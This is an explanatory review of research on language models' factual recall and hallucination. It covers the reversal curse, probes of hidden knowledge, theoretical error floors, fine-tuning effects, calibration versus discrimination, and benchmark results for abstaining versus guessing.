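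In that second case, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. Larger models didn't help, and neither did adding other facts that appeared in both orders. Models can easily reverse a statement in the prompt, so the difficulty is using what they learned in training. A likely reason is that pretraining rewards predicting later words from earlier ones. A sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington teaches the model to predict her film from her name, but not her name from the film.

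The same study found a similar asymmetry for real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it succeeded for 79% of the celebrity–parent pairs. When they gave it the parent's name from each of those pairs, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. They call this evidence tentative because they don't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and because it may have been trained later to withhold information about private individuals. Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

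Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to the same steep distribution that makes most facts rare, presumably because many facts then appear in the training data in only one order. Training on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

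Swapping the two halves of a fact does not always produce a fair question, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, *There's Still Tomorrow* was one of several films that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so "Which film premiered there?" has more than one right answer. WikiProfile deals with this by adding the director's name to the question.

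Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse as a failure of recall. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models scored higher on them. They take this as a sign that models have stored the link in both directions but can't always use it to produce an answer.

However, a model could answer the multiple-choice questions correctly without having stored a link in both directions. One reversed question asks which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that had stored only the link from Love and Money to Paterson could check each option in that direction and pick the right one. It could also rule out Friends Again, because the question names that band as the members' former group. The results suggest that models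 have often stored a fact they can't produce in reverse, but they don't show whether the link runs both ways.

### Knowledge read from inside a model

If a model has stored a fact that it can't produce, its internal computations may contain some trace of it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

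They then gave every answer external and internal scores. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing that answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it was correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the network's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text). They measured knowledge by taking all pairs of one right and one wrong answer and calculating how often the right answer scored higher.

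One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Gekhman and colleagues paired each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones. The right answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs when answers were scored by the probability of producing them, in five when scored by the probability of "True", and in all eight when scored by the probe.

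The probe did better than every external score across all three models and four kinds of fact. Its relative advantage over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also found a mismatch in models' hidden states, between the information they carried about the correct option and the information they carried about the option the model would choose.

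Other researchers doubt that much of this knowledge is hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. It usually favoured "yes" more strongly when the conclusion was valid, though, and counting only the stronger preferences as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without access to the model's internal states.

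A probe did only slightly better than these output probabilities at separating valid from invalid conclusions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.96 and the output probabilities 0.89. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the difference was less than 0.01. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, visible features such as length and completeness predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

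Their tests used artificial logic problems rather than factual recall. The results of *Inside-Out* depend only on the order of the scores, so a poorly placed cut-off can't explain them. But the Llama result, where the "True" score left a gap of only 14%, fits the broader point that output probabilities contain much of what probes detect.

Some probes also detect whether a model is likely to be right without detecting what the right answer is. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a probe applied before Llama 3.1 8B had written a word scored 0.95 on the same scale at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found that, on standard tests, probes predicted a model's correctness about as well from another model's hidden states as from its own. They suspect this is because models largely get the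 same questions right.

Probes have further limits. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that internal signs of a true answer don't generalise from one skill to another. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, report that the hidden states behind some false answers largely overlap with those behind true ones. *Inside-Out* avoids part of the problem because it compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising easy questions. It is still good evidence that models have knowledge they don't express, but only for a few kinds of fact and for models that are small by current standards.

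### How thinking helps recall

Thinking helps with mathematics problems that have several steps, but it is less obvious why it would help a model recall a single fact, such as the name of a television station. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues studied this in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), using models that can answer with thinking on or off. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of SimpleQA Verified correctly without thinking and about 28% with it. Thinking did not improve accuracy more on questions that required reasoning or several steps than on simple ones, which make up about 90% of the test.

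Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever the thinking contains. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching thinking on. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame both with thinking off and with the sentence written once, but it gave the right year, 2018, after the long filler. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

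Recalling related facts also helps. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest alongside the question with thinking turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it correctly named the tenth king of Nepal only after it had the list of earlier kings. That example is close to counting, but the model also improved on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions such as who wrote a given book.

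The related facts can also mislead the model, because it produces them from memory. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the thinking were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller difference when they compared repeated attempts at the same question.

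Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think gave right answers more consistently across the eight attempts when they used thinking, so the gains aren't explained by more varied answers making a lucky hit more likely. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step more often got at least one answer right but were less consistent. The benefit of thinking may therefore depend on training, although the models also differ in size and other ways.

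"Thinking to Recall" and "Inside-Out" share authors with the WikiProfile study, so evidence from other researchers is valuable. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that thinking raised the TriviaQA score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 45.2% to 60.1%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved only from 11.8% to 12.7%.

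They then used reinforcement learning to reward GPT-OSS-20B for right answers to TriviaQA questions, to teach it to think in ways that help recall. Its score rose by 9.9 points on other TriviaQA questions but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, a change too small to be statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that a model of this size has not stored most of the facts in SimpleQA, and better recall can't recover a missing fact. It is also possible that practice on common trivia doesn't teach a model how to recall rare facts.

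### What accuracy measures

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 21% on SimpleQA Verified without thinking and 28% with it, using the same weights. Accuracy therefore measures the knowledge a model can recall when asked a particular question under particular settings. Two models' scores can be compared as measures of recall only if their thinking settings are similar, and even then thinking may change how willing each model is to answer.

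Accuracy usually understates how many facts a model has stored, because the model fails to recall some of them. Lucky guesses and inferences raise accuracy, but usually by less. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 had stored but failed to recall 12% of the facts, and it worked out fewer than 1% without having stored them.

A wrong answer is stronger evidence of a missing fact for some models than for others. By WikiProfile's definitions, 87% of the facts that Gemma 3 1B didn't know even with thinking were not stored. The figure was 25% for GPT-5 and 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, though these two would be too low if the models guessed from the passages. The share of missing facts is probably higher for SimpleQA, whose questions are more obscure.

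## Why models give wrong answers instead of abstaining

A model that lacks a fact, or can't recall it, could avoid a wrong answer by abstaining. Grading that rewards guessing is one reason models answer anyway, but some causes are more fundamental. Pretraining teaches a model to write plausible text whether or not it has the fact. A model's confidence may also be a poor guide to which of its answers are right.

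### A floor on errors after pretraining

Kalai and colleagues ask how often a base model, which has had only pretraining, would produce false statements even if its training text contained no mistakes. They argue that writing true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true. This is because a model that reliably writes true statements must give them higher probabilities than false ones, and anyone who can read those probabilities can use them to sort true statements from false ones.

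To make the comparison exact, they imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and are therefore true. The other half are random picks from all plausible false statements. If there are E plausible false statements, the test counts a statement as "judged true" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Let V be the number of plausible true statements and m the share of test statements misjudged in this way. Then:

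error rate of the model's own statements ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The proof covers two kinds of misjudged statements, false ones above the threshold and true ones below it. Each false statement above the threshold adds 1/(2E) to m, but the model writes it with probability above 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate. When δ is small, the model gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. True statements account for at most V/E of that probability, because each has at most 1/E, so the rest must go to false ones.

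For example, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. Ignoring 29 February, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test treats the model as judging every date false. This judgment is correct for the wrong dates but incorrect for the right one, which makes up half the test, so m is 1/2. V/E is 1/364 and δ is 0, which gives a minimum error rate of 99.73%. Guessing a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.73%, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

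The birthdays that appear exactly once in a training text give an estimate of how many are missing, which can't be counted directly. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample made up of items seen only once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that birthday, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors come from the unseen birthdays, even if the model has memorised every birthday it saw once.

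The full theorem subtracts some correction terms. If s is the share of single mentions among N training statements, then with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 appears because "I don't know" counts as a valid response alongside the right date. With s at 20%, δ at 0 and 100 million statements, the floor is 18.0%. With 1 million statements it is 7.7%, so the guarantee is weak for small collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the floor. With 100 million statements, its error rate need not exceed about 20.1%. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of the result that did not cover questions or abstentions.

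The theorem assumes that each answer is arbitrary, meaning that it can't be predicted from patterns in other facts. That is roughly true of birthdays but not of nationalities, which a model can often infer from names. The first bound also requires many plausible wrong answers. For a true-or-false question, V/E is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. SimpleQA fits these assumptions fairly well, since most of its answers are dates, names or numbers with many plausible alternatives. Real models make more errors than the theorem's minimum because they also fail on facts that appear several times in their training data, as BLOOM did on TriviaQA.

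### Why the floor does not bind a model that can abstain

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, so the bound includes a term, δ, to allow for this. Suppose that in the training text, 90% of birthday questions are followed by an answer and the other 10% by "I don't know". A model that always abstains gives "I don't know" a probability of 100% instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9 and the bound no longer implies a minimum error rate.

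Pretraining tends not to produce such a model. If δ is above zero, the model could predict its training text better just by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold together. Training tends to make improvements this simple, so a base model ends up with a small δ and therefore makes errors. The training text also contains few examples of abstention. Yona and colleagues note that base models learn from authoritative internet text, which rarely expresses doubt.

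Later training has other goals and can break this link. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In principle, reinforcement learning could also teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

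In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues add that a model doesn't need to be large to recognize when it can't answer. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to assess whether it has enough to answer. But small models don't always abstain when they should. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience leaderboard listed the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with the highest hallucination rate, 99%.

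### New facts in fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example questions and answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) reported that a model that learns new facts this way starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. The 2026 paper uses "hallucination" only for a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

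The researchers sorted simple questions, such as the capital of a given state, by whether a model already knew the answer. A question was "highly known" if the model answered it correctly in all 20 tries, and "unknown" if it never did. They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 questions of each kind and tested it on highly known questions that were not in the training set.

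Over the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the test questions reached 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points. When Kaplan and colleagues left those facts out, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. Larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

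One explanation for wrong answers is that the model runs out of capacity to store facts. Another is that fine-tuning on facts it doesn't know teaches it to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Kaplan and colleagues tested a third, that learning new facts disrupts stored facts about similar things. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model was trained on a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random codes, the drop was never more than 4 points. In a test with 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the new names became more like real ones.

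A lack of room does not easily explain these results, because the random codes also took up space. Kaplan and colleagues propose that the model looks up a place by its internal representation. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece would then push the answer for Milan towards Greece too, because the two representations overlap. They also note that the old facts may still be in the weights but harder to recall.

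The damage is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known questions, then penalised the model in later training when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points. They also tried training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%, but the model learned only about 1% of the new ones. In a more realistic test with Alpaca, a set of varied instructions and responses, accuracy fell by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with the penalty and 0.9 with attention-only training.

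The results from Kaplan and colleagues are good evidence that fine-tuning can create wrong answers, at least in small models, but weaker evidence about why models don't abstain. They measured accuracy on questions the model had known and didn't test whether it would answer questions it had never known. All their training examples contained an answer, whether the names were realistic or random, so fine-tuning on answers may still teach a habit of guessing, even though that habit doesn't explain the forgetting they observed.

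Teaching a model to abstain by fine-tuning is difficult because of what Yona and colleagues call a bootstrapping paradox. The right examples depend on what the model knows at that moment, but a training set is fixed. The model learns to express false doubt if the set answers "I don't know" to a question it can answer, and learns false confidence if the set gives a confident answer to one it can't.

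### Calibration is not discrimination

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. In 2024, Wei and colleagues tested two possible signals on SimpleQA. They first asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. More confident answers were right more often, but the models overstated their confidence. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and used the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. Answers that came up more often were again more likely to be right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, the share roughly matched the accuracy.

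Both tests measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right on average. Abstaining well depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help determine which answers to withhold.

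The table compares this model with two others. Each one answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and is perfectly calibrated.

| Confidence | Right answers | AUROC | Result of withholding the less confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 | Not possible, since all have the same confidence |
| 90% on 50 and 30% on 50 | 45 of 50 and 15 of 50 | 0.81 | 45 right, 5 wrong, 50 blank |
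| 100% on 60 and 0% on 40 | 60 of 60 and 0 of 40 | 1.00 | 60 right, 0 wrong, 40 blank |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

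### The cost of abstaining

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to perfectly separate their right answers from their wrong ones. If so, a model can eliminate its errors only by also withholding many right answers, a loss the researchers call a "utility tax".

Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values from other studies of factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. A method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024 measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, and it averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. The best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on statements from biographies, which Yona and colleagues consider closer to rare facts.

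In one simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 started with 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would go from 75 right and 25 wrong to about 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 blank. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss would become negligible only at 0.95 or more.

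These counts treat the 5% as a share of all questions. The published losses fit that reading, because bell-shaped confidence scores with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.85 give losses of 52% and 27%. Of the 41 remaining answers, 5 are wrong, or about 12%, so they are less reliable than "5%" suggests. On the same assumptions, reducing errors to one in every 20 answers given would mean withholding more than 90% of the right answers.

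Yona and colleagues also cite an attempt to train models to report their own faults. The models learned to report deliberate breaches of safety rules, but this did not extend to hallucinations. They take this as a sign that a model can't report an error it has no internal record of. It could also mean that the training wasn't suited to factual mistakes.

AUROC values depend on the mix of questions. It is easier to get a high AUROC on a test that mixes capital cities with obscure television stations than on one made up only of obscure facts, because a model can be confident about the capitals and doubtful about the rest. This may help explain why *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reports 0.95 for a probe of Llama 3.1 8B, a level that Yona and colleagues describe as far above any reported method for such tasks. SimpleQA's filtering removes many easy questions, which probably makes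 a high AUROC harder to reach.

### Three Gemini models

Google's recent models offer a test of the conjecture. When Gemini 3 Pro appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) ranked it first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but gave its hallucination rate as 88%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its net score at 13. The two figures imply that it answered about 54% of the questions correctly and 41% wrongly. Three months later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 88% to 50%, with similar accuracy. In September 2026, the rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 15%.

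The table uses these rates to show wrong answers as a share of all questions. For Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, it uses the more precise figures that Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026, which differ slightly from the launch figures. The figures for Argon come from Artificial Analysis. All the figures are from the first edition of the test.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
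|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 15% | 42 |

From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell by almost 18 points and right answers by less than one. If the extra abstentions had been spread randomly across the questions Gemini 3 Pro answered, right answers would have fallen by about 11 points and wrong answers by fewer than 8. So either the newer model abstained almost entirely on questions that Gemini 3 Pro had got wrong, or new knowledge made up for the right answers it withheld.

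Over the whole sequence, wrong answers fell by four-fifths and right answers by about a tenth. Yona and colleagues' simulation also cut wrong answers by four-fifths, but it cut right answers by half. The sequence also fits poorly with their claim that most gains in factual accuracy have come from models storing more facts. Net score rose by 26 points while accuracy fell by 6, so the whole gain came from fewer wrong answers.

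However, a comparison of different models can't show how many right answers any one of them lost by abstaining. Argon may be able to answer more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro but abstain on some of them. Suppose it would get 55% right if it had to answer every question. Abstaining would then lose it 9% of its right answers and avoid five-sixths of its wrong ones. If we count answering as high confidence and abstaining as low confidence, its AUROC would be 0.87, just above the range that Yona and colleagues found. If it could get 65% right, which is plausible given that GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, abstaining would lose it 23% of its right answers, and its AUROC would be 0.78, well within that range.

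The sequence shows that Google could greatly reduce wrong answers between releases with little loss of accuracy, and that Gemini 3 Pro's high hallucination rate was not a limit for Google's models generally. It doesn't refute the conjecture that perfect separation is impossible, since 13% of Argon's answers were still wrong. To measure the loss of accuracy properly, testers would have to require Argon to answer every question, record its confidence in each answer, and plot how many right answers remain as the permitted error rate falls. Yona and colleagues recommend publishing such curves instead of single scores, and checking whether a more cautious model starts declining easy questions.

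### More right answers and more wrong ones

In 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 made more correct claims and more incorrect claims than the older o1 on PersonQA, its test of questions about people. The same thing happened on AA-Omniscience. The table uses Jackson and colleagues' figures from March 2026 for all the models except GPT-6 Astra, whose figures Artificial Analysis published in September.

| Model and thinking setting | Right | Wrong | Blank or partly correct |
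|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.7% | 45.2% | 20.1% |
| o3 | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini (high) | 24.6% | 60.4% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 40.7% | 48.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 37.6% | 32.0% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (extra high) | 43.8% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum) | 63% | 19% | 18% |

o3 gave full answers to 12 more questions in every 100 than o1 did, for a net gain of about 4 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If the two models knew the same facts, o3's additional answers were right about 31% of the time. That was enough to give o3 a higher F-score than o1 (40.0% versus 38.6%), but its net score was lower (−15 versus −11).

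GPT-5.1 went the other way, but about a month later GPT-5.2 repeated the pattern, with 6 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones per 100 questions. GPT-6 Astra then gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-5.2. These changes suggest that developers can choose how readily a model answers, to some extent separately from how much knowledge it stores.

Results from two small OpenAI models support this. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%, according to OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues. The newer model attempted about half as many questions and got nearly as many right. If o4-mini had skipped that many questions at random, it would have kept only about half its right answers. As with the Gemini models, differences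 in what the two models know could explain part of the result.

Thinking also affects how readily models answer. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which it increased hallucinations or made models less likely to abstain, and suggest that long reasoning leads models to rationalise wrong answers. Results on AA-Omniscience are more mixed. With thinking on, Kimi K2.5's right answers rose by 11 percentage points and its wrong answers by 6. GPT-5.2's right answers rose by 15 points and its wrong answers by only 2. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy stayed at 22%, but its wrong answers fell from 32% to 22% of all questions. The Claude result is the most informative about discrimination, because the same model gave fewer wrong answers while its number of right answers barely changed.

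### Answering with doubt

Yona and colleagues propose that a model give its answer and state how unsure it is, rather than choose between guessing and abstaining. Their goal, which they call "faithful uncertainty", is for the uncertainty a model expresses to match its internal uncertainty. By their definition, a model is internally uncertain if it would be likely to give conflicting answers to the same question, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek-V3 should therefore present any date it gives for that birthday as a guess.

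This goal is easier than eliminating errors because the model only has to report its confidence, which its weights already determine, and doesn't have to know whether its answer is true. Yona and colleagues compare such a model to a doctor, whom patients trust for being clear about which diagnoses are certain and which are hypotheses. They acknowledge that current models are far from this goal and usually sound confident even when they are not. They find it encouraging that models trained to think express their confidence better than other models, even in studies where the thinking models hallucinate more.

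A user could gain a good deal if the model marked doubtful answers instead of withholding them. In the earlier example, the model is 90% confident on 50 questions and 30% confident on the other 50. If it abstains on the second group, the user loses 15 right answers. If it marks those answers as doubtful, the user keeps all 15 but also receives 35 wrong ones with the same warning. This helps someone who can check a list of candidates, but abstaining is better for users who tend to skip over warnings.

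Expressing doubt makes better use of a model's confidence signal, but it helps users find errors only if the model tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is 60% confident in every answer would be perfectly faithful if it put "probably" before each one, yet users couldn't tell which answers to check. Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging because it carries no information, but it is the faithful response for such a model.

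Faithful doubt also doesn't reveal errors that a model makes consistently. Gemma 2 9B gave a 76% probability that BMW made the Volvo B58 bus, so a faithful answer would have named the wrong company with fair confidence. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge can fix them. By their definition, a confident error is still a hallucination even when the confidence is faithful, so their remedy would reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them.

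Yona and colleagues consider objections to work on getting models to express doubt. One is that it would draw effort away from making models more accurate. They reply that companies already have strong reasons to improve accuracy, and that the two goals complement each other. Another is that people prefer decisive answers, which may be partly why training on human preferences makes models sound so sure. Yona and colleagues suggest that models flag only the doubtful part of a long response, such as one date or one line of code. This seems workable for long answers but helps less with short questions, where the doubtful date may be the whole answer.

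The strongest objection is that better probes may find a reliable internal signal of truth, which would let models abstain while withholding far fewer correct answers. The results of "Inside-Out" give this some support, but Yona and colleagues doubt that a single signal works for all rare facts, since probes have generalised poorly so far. The two approaches are compatible, however, because a better internal signal would improve both abstention and stated doubt.

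It is hard to test whether a model's hedging is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's own uncertainty. A model could learn to hedge whenever a question contains an unusual name, regardless of how uncertain it is. It would look faithful on a test of rare facts but would hedge needlessly on obscure subjects it knew well. Yona and colleagues therefore want tests that show whether a model's hedging depends on its internal state. They also want models to distinguish an ambiguous question from a fact they don't know, since the user can resolve the ambiguity by rephrasing the question but has to look up the fact.

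## Whether short-answer scores predict hallucination in other uses

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that answers short questions accurately also writes accurate long answers. The most direct test is to ask a model for the same facts in both forms.

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, did this with 16 open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They took 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed, and prepared five factual questions on each. Every model answered the five questions separately, then answered one longer query that asked for all five facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each fact in both versions.

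Almost every model did better on the separate questions, though most scored between 30% and 50% either way. For 73 to 78% of the facts, both answers received the same grade, which includes cases where they were wrong in different ways. If the right dates are 264 to 241 BCE, for example, the answers "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" count as agreement. Every model got more facts wrong both times than right both times.

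The table shows what such results mean for a hypothetical model that gets 45% right separately and 40% right together, with 75% agreement.

| Per 100 facts | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when asked alone | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong when asked alone | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model's accuracy differs by only 5 points between short and long answers, but its long answers miss a third of the facts it got right when asked about each one alone. At these accuracies, short and long answers would agree 51% of the time by chance, so short answers predict long ones about half as well as they could.

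Some of the disagreement between short and long answers comes from the grader, which matched a human annotator on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. If its mistakes were independent, the two answers would get different grades for about 12% of facts even for a perfectly consistent model. The true rate of disagreement may therefore be closer to 17% than to the measured 25%.

Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, which ul Islam and colleagues attribute to the growing load of handling several requests at once. But most of these models scored below 51.3% on separate questions, which suggests that the first question on each topic tended to be easier. The researchers also found that a model was more likely to be right after a run of right answers (57% after four, against a baseline of 30%) and less likely after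 a run of wrong ones. But runs of right answers are more common when the topic is famous or the model is strong, so these figures don't establish that one error causes the next.

There is some evidence that models retrieve a fact differently in the two settings. Ul Islam and colleagues switched off parts of the networks one at a time to find which ones each answer depended on. The parts behind the two answers overlapped more when both answers were right or both were wrong. Measures of this overlap predicted, with an AUROC of 0.85, whether the two grades would match. All of this comes from small models, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest ones, though agreement barely changed with size within the range tested.

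### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A biography or a report has no reference answers, unlike a query for five set facts, because nobody knows in advance what the model will include. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) traces the usual way of scoring such text to FActScore, a 2023 method. A language model splits the text into short claims that each state one fact, the system retrieves evidence, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports each claim. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

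Such a score has the same weakness as attempted accuracy, since a model can do well by writing three safe sentences. LongFact, a set of prompts from 2024, came with a scoring method called SAFE that checks claims with Google Search and also rewards quantity. *FactAlign* (2024), which studied how to train models to write accurate long answers, used LongFact's main measure, F1@100. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims that are supported) and recall (the number of supported claims divided by 100, capped at 1). An answer with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, so it scores 18%. An answer with 80 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones scores 80%. The prompts ask for as many details as possible, so length is part of the task, but a user who wanted a brief and reliable answer would prefer the one with 10 claims.

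FActScore puts claims that Wikipedia contradicts in the same class as claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention. A later method, VeriScore, separates them with three labels: supported, contradicted and unresolved. The unresolved label matters a great deal for obscure subjects.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

Saeed and Razniewski applied the three labels to encyclopedias that models wrote without sources. They had a model write an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, with Wikipedia-style links to other subjects. They removed duplicates and links too general for an article, such as "engineer", then had the model write about each remaining subject and repeated the process with the links in the new articles. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini produced about a million articles this way, and a version of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B produced about 120,000 each. Including some smaller collections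 on set topics, the total is about 1.3 million.

They then drew 1,000 of GPT-5 mini's articles at random. Wikipedia had a page on 567 of the subjects. For each of these, a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims and compared them with the Wikipedia page. On average, the page supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unresolved.

Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with GPT-5 mini's more than 21 points higher score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The two figures are hard to compare because an unresolved claim isn't a wrong answer. Wikipedia supported about 97% of the claims it could settle.

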